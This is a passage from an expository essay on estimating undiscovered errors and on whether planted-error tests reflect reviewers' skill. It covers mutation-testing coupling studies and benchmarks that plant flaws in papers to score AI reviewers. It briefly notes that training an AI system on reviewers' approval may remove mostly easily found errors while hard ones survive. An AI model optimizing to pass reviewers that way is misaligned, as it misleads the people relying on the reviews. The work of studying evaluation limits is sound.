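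Testers can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by comparing two reviewers. If one finds 30 natural errors, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, then the second reviewer found a third of the first one's errors. The second reviewer's 20 errors are presumably also a third of the total, so the total is 60. Together they found 40, so 20 are left. This assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, which Cook, in an article on the method, calls its most questionable assumption. When some errors are harder than others, both reviewers tend to find the same easy ones, so the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) tried several versions of the method on real software inspections and found that none was accurate enough with too few inspectors. It recommended versions that allow for differences in difficulty. Even those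 versions have little data on errors so hard that nobody finds them.

### Weighting each kind by how often reviewers catch it

Cook suggests estimating each kind of error separately, since errors of one kind may be about equally hard to find even when errors in general are not. Litvak has a similar idea for AI reviewers. He wants to learn how common each kind of error is in real papers, which would supply the missing weights w.

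He would run the best available AI reviewer, or several together, on a random sample of real papers and sort the errors it reports by kind. He would then divide each count by the detection rate for that kind in a planted-error test. Suppose the reviewer reports 45 sign errors and 6 faulty definitions, and catches 90 per cent of planted sign errors but only 10 per cent of planted faulty definitions. Faulty definitions look rare in its reports only because it misses most of them. Each one it reports stands for ten in the papers, so the estimate is 60 faulty definitions, compared with 50 sign errors.

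This applies Mills's formula to one kind of error at a time, so planted and natural errors need to be equally easy to find only within each kind. The method also requires a good estimate of the detection rate for every kind, and small rates are hard to estimate. If a tester plants ten errors of one kind and the reviewer catches one, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 0.3 per cent or as high as 44 per cent. Each reported error might then represent two errors or several hundred. Litvak planted 100 errors from 62 kinds, fewer than two per kind on average, so his results could support weights only for much broader groups of errors.

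False positives are another difficulty. If a reviewer wrongly reports one faulty definition, the calculation adds ten that do not exist.

The method cannot estimate how many errors there are of a kind that no reviewer ever catches, because the number reported and the detection rate are both zero, and zero divided by zero has no definite value. The papers might contain no errors of that kind or thousands. Litvak acknowledges this, and seven of his own planted errors escaped every system he tried, so he thinks the method probably won't work yet. The method also leaves out any kind of error that the tester never planted, because there is no detection rate to divide by.

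### The chance that the next error is of a new kind

A different approach is to keep a log of natural errors and see how often new kinds turn up. If every error in the last thousand was of a familiar kind, a new kind is unlikely to turn up next, at least while conditions stay the same. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts a number on this:

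chance that the next error found is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (errors logged)

Suppose a journal has logged 200 errors, and 12 kinds of error appear in the log exactly once. The estimated chance that the next error will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6 per cent. To see why, imagine picking one logged error at random and treating it as the newest. Its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it appears once in the log, which is true of 12 of the 200 errors.

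With so few errors, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee proved by McAllester and Ortiz. If N errors are drawn independently, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true chance, with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 errors and 95 per cent confidence, that is 36 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be of much use. Guaranteeing an estimate within 5 points takes more than 10,000 logged errors. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of kinds of error, so the estimate will usually be closer than this.

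Software testers can collect samples far larger than that. A *fuzzer* is a program that runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats fuzzing like searching a rainforest for new species, where each input is an animal and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image-processing library, he had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 95 in 124.8 million, or less than 1 in a million.

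No input had crashed the library. Böhme counts a crashing path as its own species, so the chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a first crash. A tester who has found no crashes can therefore still put a limit on the chance of finding one, and can stop when that limit is low enough.

That limit covers only the inputs that the fuzzer is able to generate, as Böhme notes. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) add in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never reaches. The equivalent for a reviewer is an error the reviewer cannot recognise, which never enters the log. The Good–Turing estimate concerns the next error *found*, and the kinds that reviewers find may differ greatly from the kinds that are present. Suppose one kind makes up 20 per cent of natural errors, and reviewers catch it 1 per cent of the time and everything else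 80 per cent of the time. Its share of the errors found is:

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.3 per cent

A log of 200 errors would probably contain no errors of this kind. The journal could correctly conclude that the next error found will almost certainly be of a familiar kind, even though a fifth of the errors in its papers are of a kind it has never recorded. The estimate therefore cannot replace u.

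The estimate also requires conditions to stay the same. Many fuzzers adapt by concentrating on inputs like those that reached new parts of the program, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates of remaining risk are then much too low. An engineer who trusts them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach an acceptable level of risk. A journal's log would have a similar weakness if authors began to write papers with a new AI system, because the old log would contain little evidence about that system's mistakes.

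Errors that arrive in groups can instead make the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) imagine a program whose 100th input reaches a long stretch of unvisited code, adding about a thousand new pieces at once. The log then contains 1,021 pieces seen exactly once in 100 runs, and the formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, find three, and get an estimate of 3 per cent. Someone logging errors in papers could likewise count the papers that contain at least one error seen only once, because one misunderstanding may produce several new errors in the same paper.

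The chance that the next error is of a new kind also depends on how finely the tester divides errors into kinds. It ranges from certainty, if every error counts as its own kind, to zero, if all errors count as one. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used related methods to estimate how much of the data from wearable motion sensors falls into rarely seen categories. On the same data, their estimate rose when they expanded 14 activity categories to 44 by adding sensor tilt, and again when they added intensity of movement, which made 78. The streak bias in the hot-hand study would count as new under a fine classification but not under one with a single entry for selection bias.

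Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to AI systems in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A developer runs the system on a series of tasks and notes whether each run contains a new kind of failure. The method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain one. The developer may check this limit after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, which with ordinary statistics would make the result look better than it is. In a trial on records of AI coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10 per cent.

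The method can work with an unreliable judge of failures, such as an AI model, if every real failure has some chance of receiving a check that reveals it. Otherwise the judge could miss a whole class of failures, and the limit would not cover them. For unconceived errors, people may have no such check. Li and colleagues also point out that their limit does not account for how much harm a failure does. A failure too rare to appear in any feasible sample could still be a disaster, and no sampling method can rule that out.

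### What survives review

Reviewers remove the kinds of errors they are good at finding, so the kinds they are bad at finding make up a larger share of the errors after a review than before it.

Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 errors. Fifty are of a hard kind that reviewers miss 90 per cent of the time. Reviewers miss the other 950 only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the reviews are independent, so a second reviewer's chance of catching an error of a given kind does not depend on whether the first reviewer missed it.

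| Stage | Hard errors | Other errors | Hard errors as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one review | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After two reviews | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| After three reviews | 36.5 | 1 | 97% |

Although all the reviewers are equally skilled, the first review catches 86 per cent of the errors, the second catches 64 per cent of those left, and the third catches only 25 per cent of those still left. A good score on fresh work therefore does not reliably predict how well a critic will do on work that others have already checked. If the reviews are not independent, for instance because the same AI model does them all, the later ones may catch even less.

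Software engineers have seen for decades that the faults left in a program get harder to find as testing continues. Malaiya (2020), in a lecture from his course *Quantitative Cyber-Security*, says that for this reason there is no average fault. He cites data on a large IBM product from which most of the easily found bugs had gone. He also warns that methods that treat undiscovered faults as no harder to find than discovered ones will underestimate how many remain. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval may similarly remove mostly the easily found errors before anyone reviews its work.

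Selection also distorts Mills's estimate when a tester uses it on work that has already had a review. In the example, 140 errors survive the first review, 45 of them hard. A tester now plants 100 errors of the ordinary kinds, and a second reviewer catches 90. The reviewer also catches 90 natural errors, about 85 ordinary and 5 hard. Mills's formula gives 100 × 90 / 90, or 100 natural errors, which would leave 10, but 50 actually remain. The planted errors were too easy because they had not been through the first review. Planting them before that review would correct the estimate, but only if the tester knew about the hard kind and planted it in its natural proportion.

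## Do simple planted faults stand in for complex real ones? Evidence from software

The limits in the last section would be much narrower if reviewers who catch planted errors also tended to catch errors of other kinds. Software engineers have studied this possibility since the 1970s, and their results are the best evidence against the weak claim. The engineers argue that a planted fault doesn't have to resemble a real one, as long as whatever catches the planted fault also catches the real one. A smoke alarm that reacts to burnt toast will probably react to an electrical fire too, even though the two have little in common except smoke.

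### Mutation testing on a three-line program

Programmers check a program with a *test suite*, a set of tests that each run part of the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. To find out whether a suite would detect a fault, engineers use *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many copies of the program, changes one small thing in each, and runs the suite on every copy. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the share of mutants that the suite detects is the suite's *mutation score*. Mutation testing is therefore a known-answer test in which the suite takes the place of the reviewer.

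*Lecture 2*, a set of notes from a software engineering course, illustrates the method with a function, min(a, b), that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

Suppose the suite has only one test, which checks that min(2, 1) returns 1. The table shows what three mutants return for that call and for min(1, 2), which should also return 1.

| Mutant | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) |
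|---|---|---|
| Replace < with > | 2 (caught) | 2 (caught) |
| Delete the first two lines | 1 (missed) | 2 (caught) |
| Replace < with ≤ | 1 (missed) | 1 (missed) |

The single test misses the deletion because b happens to be the right answer, so the tester adds min(1, 2) to the suite. No test can catch the last mutant, because it returns a different variable from the original only when a and b are equal, so the output is the same. It is not really a fault, so the tester should leave it out of the score.

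Suppose a programmer makes a messier mistake, and an earlier line accidentally overwrites a with b. The code looks nothing like the mutant with the deleted lines, but it also always returns b, so min(1, 2) catches it. The tester added that test to catch the mutant, and it also caught a fault they had never thought of. When tests that catch a simple planted fault also catch a real one, the two faults are said to be *coupled*.

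Coupling can fail even in a program this small. Suppose the programmer believes that "smaller" means "closer to zero" and compares the numbers without their minus signs. Then min(−3, 2) returns 2 instead of −3. Both tests still pass, even though they catch every mutant that any test could catch.

### Two assumptions about programmers and faults

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the *coupling effect*. Mutation testing also relies on the *competent programmer hypothesis* that programmers write correct or nearly correct programs.

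In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated both assumptions more exactly. To them, a competent programmer "had a good understanding of the task", which rules out the programmer who misunderstood "smaller". They treated the coupling effect as an open question, asking whether test data that distinguishes a program from its mutants also distinguishes the program from the much larger set of programs that a competent person might have written instead.

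Budd and colleagues proved that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones, an effect called coupling, for decision tables, which are lists of rules that match combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. A mutant changes one "don't care" entry in a rule to "yes" or "no". Under certain assumptions, test data that catches all these mutants also distinguishes the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One of the assumptions is that no two rules lead to the same actions. When Budd and colleagues dropped it, they found two different tables that gave the same results on test data that caught every mutant. So coupling can be proved for some simple programs but doesn't hold for all programs, and whether it holds for ordinary software is an empirical question.

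### How often real faults are coupled to mutants

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes it. They also created mutants of the corrected code by making common changes such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement. If the extra test caught a mutant that the rest of the suite missed, they counted the fault as coupled.

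By this measure 73 per cent of the faults were coupled, and 95 were not. The team examined each of the 95 by hand and judged that better mutation tools could deal with 32 of them. In one, for example, a developer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. The other 63, which the study gives as 17 per cent of all the faults, had no obvious mutant that would be coupled to them:

| Why no suitable mutant exists | Faults |
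|---|---|
| The algorithm was wrong or too simple | 37 |
| The program contained extra code that had to go | 7 |
| The code called a wrong but related method | 5 |
| The fault depended on its context | 4 |
| Numerical error, such as a number too large to store | 4 |
| The code broke a rule that it or a library relied on | 3 |
| Only one specific wrong value would show the fault | 3 |

Of the faults in this list, the wrong algorithms come closest to conceptual flaws, since a program can correctly carry out the wrong procedure. But not all of the 63 faults are deep, and one was just a wrong character for the letter Ê in a table.

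The 73 per cent figure needs qualification. The extra test caught new mutants 94 per cent of the time when it ran lines of code that the other tests had never run, but 59 per cent of the time when it ran no new lines. Some of the coupling therefore comes from reaching neglected code, where a test is likely to catch many kinds of fault. Similarly, a reviewer who reads an appendix that everyone else skips is likely to catch many kinds of error.

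The measure also starts from tests that catch the real fault, and shows that they usually catch some new mutant as well. A tester wants to know the reverse, whether a test that catches the mutant will catch the fault, and some tests might not. Just and colleagues addressed this with 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 194 of the faults, they had both suites that caught the fault and suites that missed it, and they compared mutation scores using only mutants in code that both suites ran. Suites that caught the fault had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194. In a randomly chosen pair of one suite that caught the fault and one that missed it, the probability that the first had the higher score averaged between 66 and 81 per cent, depending on the program, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Mutation scores are therefore informative about real faults, though far from decisive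 about any one of them. For uncoupled faults, the correlation between score and detection was negligible or even negative.

A larger study at Google found a similar figure. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 bugs that the company's developers had marked as high priority. For 1,043 of them, or about 70 per cent, mutation testing at the time the bug was introduced would have shown developers a mutant that their tests missed but that the test written for the eventual fix catches. The existing tests already ran the code in question, so the result does not come from pointing developers to code that no test ran.

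The team inspected a random 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. Stronger versions of Google's existing changes would have helped with 14, and new types of change with 13. They could think of no suitable mutant for the remaining 23, some of which came from subtle but valid changes to a program's configuration and others from mistakes in a specification or protocol. If the sample is typical, bugs of this kind make up about 14 per cent of all the bugs in the study, though with so small a sample the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10 to 18 per cent. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can help developers check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

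The agreement between the studies is encouraging, though they are not fully independent, because René Just worked on both and they define coupling in much the same way. Both used only faults that somebody had found, understood and fixed, so neither percentage covers faults still in the programs. Just and his colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept the 357 they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes to the code.

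### Mutants rarely look like real faults

Mutants mostly don't closely resemble the faults that programmers make, despite the high coupling between them. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild real bugs from mutations by starting with the corrected version of a file and searching for a chain of small changes that would turn it back into the faulty version. With the eleven standard kinds of change in a popular mutation tool, they fully rebuilt 14 of 471 files. Adding five more flexible kinds raised this to 27, or about 6 per cent.

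The main obstacle was that faulty code often contains something the corrected code doesn't, such as a call to another part of the program or a block that runs only under some condition. A tool can easily delete a call, but to insert the right one in the right place, it has to choose among practically unlimited possibilities. Stein and colleagues still think that most bugs are small departures from correct code, and that the tools don't make the right changes.

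Four of the five programs in this study were also among those that Just and colleagues used, so different programs can't explain the contrast between 6 per cent and 73 per cent. The two figures measure different things, since rebuilding a bug requires the same code, while coupling requires only that the same test fails. In the min example, overwriting a and deleting two lines are different mistakes, but both make the program return b. A test compares results, so it can catch faults with many causes, including ones its writer never considered. Stein and colleagues speculate that coupling may be strong enough to make mutation testing work without realistic mutants.

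### Better mutants

Engineers have tried to couple the remaining faults by making mutants more realistic. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2016) built mutants from a project's own vocabulary. The tool might replace a variable with another available at the same point, or a number with one from elsewhere in the project. Adding these tailored mutants to the traditional ones coupled 14 per cent more faults, for a total of 80 per cent of the 253 faults studied. But there were about four times as many tailored mutants as traditional ones.

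Other engineers plant bugs by reversing bug fixes. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* reports that IBIR, a tool based on this idea, revealed about 90 per cent of the real faults considered, compared with 73 per cent for PIT, a standard tool. IBIR also made about twice as many mutants, which may explain part of its lead. Kim, Park and Yoo (2023), in *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, found that reversing the fixes may not be necessary. They used a bug-repair program as a mutation tool, and it produced 14 per cent more couplings with real faults than PIT did.

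Language models can now write mutants too. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that between 23.5 and 47.3 per cent of the mutants from four older tools were coupled to the corresponding real bug, and that the share was higher for language models. These figures are shares of mutants, not bugs, so they aren't comparable with the 73 per cent above. A tool could score well by making many mutants coupled to the same few bugs. The models may also have seen some of the bugs in training, because researchers in this field rely heavily on a few public collections of bugs.

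*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes using such mutants in industry to generate new tests. About half of the new tests ran only lines of code that existing tests already ran, yet they found faults that all the existing tests had missed. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) alternates between one language model that writes tests and another that writes mutants, so that each improves against the other. The method was better than earlier methods at catching real defects.

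Most of these systems show the model only the program. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, also shows it the existing tests so that it can target mutants at what those tests leave unchecked. Kiele reports that this makes the model more effective at exposing a test suite's weaknesses. Someone testing an AI critic could similarly give the error-planting model some of the critic's past reviews. The model would then look for errors the critic is likely to miss, although it could still plant only errors it can think of.

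Researchers disagree about how much realism matters. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that only mutants resembling real bugs give meaningful insight into a test suite, but this is hard to reconcile with how well the standard tools do. A more defensible position is that realism matters mainly for the faults that crude mutants don't reach.

### Do these results apply to reviewers?

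Somebody has to supply the right answer that a test compares with the program's result. In the study by Just and colleagues, developers already knew the real fault when they wrote the decisive tests, so they knew what the program should have done. If the programmer who misread "smaller" had written the test for min(−3, 2), they would have given 2 as the expected answer, and the faulty program would have passed. A reviewer isn't given the right answers and may share the author's mistaken idea of what the work should do. Coupling between faults doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know which result is wrong.

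Coupling probably also depends on how reviewers find errors. Spreadsheet-checking programs look for suspicious patterns, and in Aurigemma and Panko's comparison they did far worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Test suites, which check results, show much more coupling. A reviewer who recalculates a total or reruns an analysis works more like a test suite. In 1985, for example, a reviewer of the hot-hand study could have simulated thousands of players with no hot hand, each taking 100 shots. The average difference would not have been zero, and the reviewer would have discovered the streak bias without being told about it.

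This is a possible answer to the strong claim, because a simple planted error may be coupled to one nobody has thought of if the same check exposes both. It does not help much with errors of framing, because recalculating the results of the record-keeping trial would not reveal that the trial measured the wrong thing.

The way testers make planted errors may matter too. In 2005, Andrews, Briand and Labiche reported in *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* that mechanically generated mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. This evidence is weak because only one of their eight programs contained real faults. But in tests of reviewers, people or AI models usually choose the planted errors, so the coupling figures for mechanical mutants may not apply to those errors.

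To establish coupling for reviewers, researchers would need work that contains both planted errors and natural errors of other kinds, and many reviews of it. They would then ask whether reviewers who catch the planted errors are more likely to catch the natural ones. As with software, they would have to allow for which parts each reviewer examined. Suppose 100 people review a paper with one planted and one natural error, both in an appendix that only 50 of them read. Of those 50, 40 catch the planted error and 30 catch the natural one, and catching one has no bearing on catching the other:

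| Reviewers | Number | Caught the natural error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the appendix, caught the planted error | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Read the appendix, missed the planted error | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Did not read the appendix | 50 | 0 |

Among people who read the appendix, there was no coupling between catching the planted error and catching the natural one, although the two were strongly associated overall. Of all those who caught the planted error, 60 per cent also caught the natural one, compared with 10 per cent (6 out of 60) of those who missed the planted one.

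If both errors are in the same copy, a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may also stop looking. With an AI critic, researchers can avoid this by putting each error in a separate copy. They can also run the critic many times on each copy to measure how much its results vary, since it may catch an error in one run and miss it in the next, unlike a test suite, which normally gives the same result every time. Researchers could then compare many critics, or many versions of one critic, to see whether those that catch the planted error more often also catch the natural one more often. They should report the results separately for each kind of natural error, since an average of 73 per cent could include a kind with no coupling.

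A study like this can use only natural errors that somebody has already found. Its result extends to undiscovered errors only if they are coupled to planted ones just as often. They are probably coupled less often, because somebody is more likely to have already found an error that is closely coupled to the simple ones reviewers catch every day.

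## Planting conceptual flaws and omissions in research papers

A coupling study that plants only mechanical changes, such as a flipped sign, reveals little about how reviewers handle faulty reasoning. Since 2025 several teams have gone further, planting errors in research papers such as flawed experiments, conclusions that the results don't support, and missing information. Their work shows that a conceptual flaw can meet the four conditions for planting, as long as a reader can use the rest of the paper to show that it is wrong. The reported scores range from 10 per cent to over 80 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the teams wrote the errors and what they counted as a catch.

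### Errors written by experts

*SciReview*, a benchmark for AI reviewers, starts from research texts by experts. A specialist in the field alters each text to contain a few conceptual errors and writes an explanation of each one as the reference answer. The errors must look plausible in context and be serious enough to mislead a researcher who relies on them. The rules exclude mistakes that a reviewer could settle by looking up a fact. According to a second summary of *SciReview*, a reviewer can find the remaining errors only by working through the argument again from the text. The team also graded the errors' difficulty by how many of three AI models agreed on them.

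OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 62 per cent of the errors on average. No model found every error in more than one text. When the team disqualified any run with a false positive, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reviews the experts rated highest overall, still scored 45 per cent.

Under the harsher rule, a review that finds three of four errors and raises one false positive scores zero instead of 75 per cent. GPT-5.4's drop in score therefore suggests that most of its reviews contained at least one false positive. The second summary also suggests that high scores without the penalty may come from matching surface patterns rather than rederiving the argument. That goes beyond the evidence, because a reviewer who reworks every argument but also reports doubtful points would show the same drop. An editor with time to check each comment might still prefer GPT-5.4,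 but it would be a poor choice for rejecting papers automatically.

### Errors that break a paper's own claims

Experts are slow and expensive, so most teams have AI models write the errors. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) began with 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. An AI model listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, altered the text so that the claim no longer held. They told the model to insert a core conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and could be detected from the text alone. If an error affected several passages, the model could change them all.

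The model had no list of kinds of error to choose from, so the content of each paper determined what went wrong in it. This partly addresses the worry about incomplete lists, but the set can still include only kinds of error that the model can come up with.

Most of the errors were too easy to find. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 9,154 of them, rejected those it judged too obvious, then searched the altered papers for the rest and discarded any it found. Only 468 passed these and the other checks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the same process. The final benchmark has 713 pairs of a paper and an error, with 448 of the errors written by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5. Human annotators examined 118 errors and judged 110 valid. The other eight restated assumptions, simplifications or limitations that the papers already had.

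Xi and colleagues then asked five models to look for errors and return up to ten excerpts, with the most serious first. A model was credited with catching an error if any excerpt overlapped enough with a passage the error affected, or if an AI judge decided that the two matched. Under this rule, a model can still score when it objects to the correct sentence for a mistaken reason. GPT-5 did best, with a catch rate of 39.1 per cent, but its first excerpt alone was right only 9 per cent of the time.

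The score of 39.1 per cent isn't comparable with the 62 per cent for *SciReview*, because it comes from testing 2025 models on errors that had survived a deliberate search. A model also doesn't always miss the same errors. GPT-5 found 31 per cent of the errors in its own set, although it had missed all of them during the filtering. The final test used a looser definition of finding an error, which explains some of this, but chance variation between runs probably explains some too.

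### Conceptual errors are not always the hardest

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four kinds of error in papers from eight subjects, ranging from econometrics to genomics. The first was small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. The others were false claims, faulty reasoning (such as a circular argument or a proof that skips a case), and faulty experiments, such as a study that reverses cause and effect. One AI model wrote the changes, and another removed any that looked like typos or were not errors.

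The criteria for a catch were stricter than in *FLAWS*. The reviewer had to quote the altered passage, and an AI judge had to agree that the reviewer's explanation identified the planted error. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each of three systems caught in a set of 24 papers. OpenAIReview is a free program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, and Reviewer3 is a commercial service.

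| System | Mathematics | Claims | Reasoning | Experiments | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 45.8 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| OpenAIReview using GPT-5.5 | 47.3 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 85.2 | 71.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 35.4 | 26.5 |

The two systems that use GPT-5.5 did worst on mathematics, the most mechanical category, so errors that are harder to plant are not always harder to catch. A flipped sign is easy to plant and easy to prove wrong, but a reviewer has to check that equation to find it. When a study reverses cause and effect, a reviewer can see signs of the error throughout a paragraph.

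The table also partly supports the weak claim that a planted-error score is poor evidence about other kinds of error. A tester who planted only mathematical changes would have rated the first two systems about equal, but they differ by 18 points on faulty experiments. The same tester would have rightly concluded that Reviewer3 catches far fewer errors, since it comes last in every column. Reviewer3 makes only a handful of high-priority comments per paper, which lowers its scores. In this small set, scores on one kind of error are enough to tell strong systems from weak ones on the other kinds, but not to compare two strong ones.

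Some of the planted errors may not be errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors, and 5 to be ambiguous. If that sample is representative, 17.5 per cent of all the planted errors are doubtful. The best system, which caught 71.6 per cent of the planted errors, would then have caught 87 per cent of the valid ones (71.6 / 82.5) if it caught none of the doubtful ones, and 66 per cent ((71.6 − 17.5) / 82.5) if it caught all of them. That range is wider than many of the gaps between systems.

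Difficulty also varies among conceptual errors. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to plant eight categories of error in conference papers, averaging more than ten valid errors per paper. A reader could find some of these only by comparing distant sections, such as the abstract and the experiments. GPT-5 found 51.4 per cent of the errors in a single pass. Reviewers generally caught logical flaws and open inconsistencies more easily than subtle exaggeration. An exaggerated claim may not contradict anything specific, so the reviewer has to judge how strong a claim the evidence supports.

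The scores also depend on which AI model writes the errors. Tu and colleagues found that several reviewing models caught, on average, 62 per cent of the errors written by GPT-5 and 43 per cent of those written by xAI's Grok 4. Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI models may write the sort of mistake that AI models notice. If so, the scores would overstate how well critics catch the errors that matter most to human experts.

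### Reviews that did not react to faulty logic

The tests so far count how often a reviewer points to a planted error. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, instead measured whether the review as a whole changes when a paper's logic breaks. They represent a paper as a chain of support. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding. An AI model extracted this chain from each paper and then broke one link, in one of three ways:

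- It overstated the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or by removing a condition. In one paper, a method that beat certain earlier methods now beat "all existing models".
- It added a conclusion that no experiment supported. A paper reporting a 5 per cent gain in accuracy now also mentioned a gain of 7 per cent.
- It weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed from it.

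The model carried each change through the text, tables and captions, and an AI judge checked each one. As a control, the team made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving the tables to the end. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of AI reviewing, this produced 391 damaging and 540 harmless versions of 133 papers.

Each AI reviewer then reviewed the original and altered versions. A reviewer that detected the broken logic should, on average, have written more negative reviews of the altered papers, with lower scores and more discussion of soundness. Dycke and Gurevych found no significant effect. They compared averages because a review cannot list every concern, and a referee might reasonably use the space to discuss a paper's lack of novelty instead.

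The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with a system that catches 70 per cent of planted reasoning errors. Xi and colleagues object that Dycke and Gurevych asked the systems for a review without asking them to find errors. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper, and did better when asked specifically for errors. An average can also hide errors that a reviewer found. A reviewer that replaces one of its ten complaints with a correct remark about the 7 per cent gain has found the error, but its score and tone may stay the same. Some of the edits were small enough that a fair referee might notice them without lowering the score.

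The result still matters to anyone who uses AI reviews as is, such as an editor who looks only at the recommendation or a developer who trains a system to raise an AI reviewer's score. Both rely on outputs that did not change when a paper's logic was broken.

### Deleting what a paper ought to contain

The section on the conditions for planting argued that omissions are awkward to plant, because a tester can delete only what a paper already includes. Litvak's benchmark used 62 kinds of error, ranging from statistical mistakes to unsound causal inference and unjustified generalisation. His first version was too easy, and he made it harder mainly by removing text, which shows how much even this limited method can add. He deleted a required statistical transformation from one paper. From another he cut the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, without which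 a reader can hardly judge the study's claims.

An AI judge decided whether each comment precisely matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked a few decisions. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, while the best of them, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, caught 71. Adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. One of these tools, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper and caught only 57 errors on its own, but it caught the most errors that no other system found. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining different models.

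Pooling the systems' comments gives readers more to sort through, and the benchmark doesn't measure that burden. The eleven systems whose results Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them duplicates. The best system made 512, and at most a small fraction of those can correspond to its 71 catches. Nobody checked whether the others were correct. Litvak observes that the more successful systems tended to raise more issues, so some of their advantage may come from making more comments.

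All seven errors that escaped every system were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about *preregistration* (publishing a plan before collecting data) and their assurance that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about this.

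Perhaps so, but the altered paper looks the same as an honest one whose authors never preregistered anything. Such papers are common, and a reviewer who has seen many may not think the gap worth mentioning. But a reviewer who asks every author about unreported measures would have caught this error without noticing anything specific to this paper. Litvak also gives no separate detection rate for omissions, so we know which planted errors were hardest to catch but not how often the systems miss omissions in general. Tu and colleagues found that one category of omission, missing ethical disclosures, was relatively easy to catch.

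### How often people notice a missing step

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared omissions with other errors directly, though not in research papers. They gave each of 800 people one item, which consisted of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning towards a moral verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the team had deleted an important step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that the picture and description did not support. Two annotators checked a sample of the altered items and confirmed the intended error in 95.8 per cent of cases.

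Participants judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They said yes for 39.4 per cent of the omissions, 69.0 per cent of the contradictions and 66.3 per cent of the invented details. They also said yes for 15.5 per cent of the sound items, and they didn't have to name the error, so some of their yes answers on flawed items must be false alarms too. Subtracting the rate for sound items leaves about 24 points for omissions and 51 to 54 for the other errors, which makes the relative gap between them look larger.

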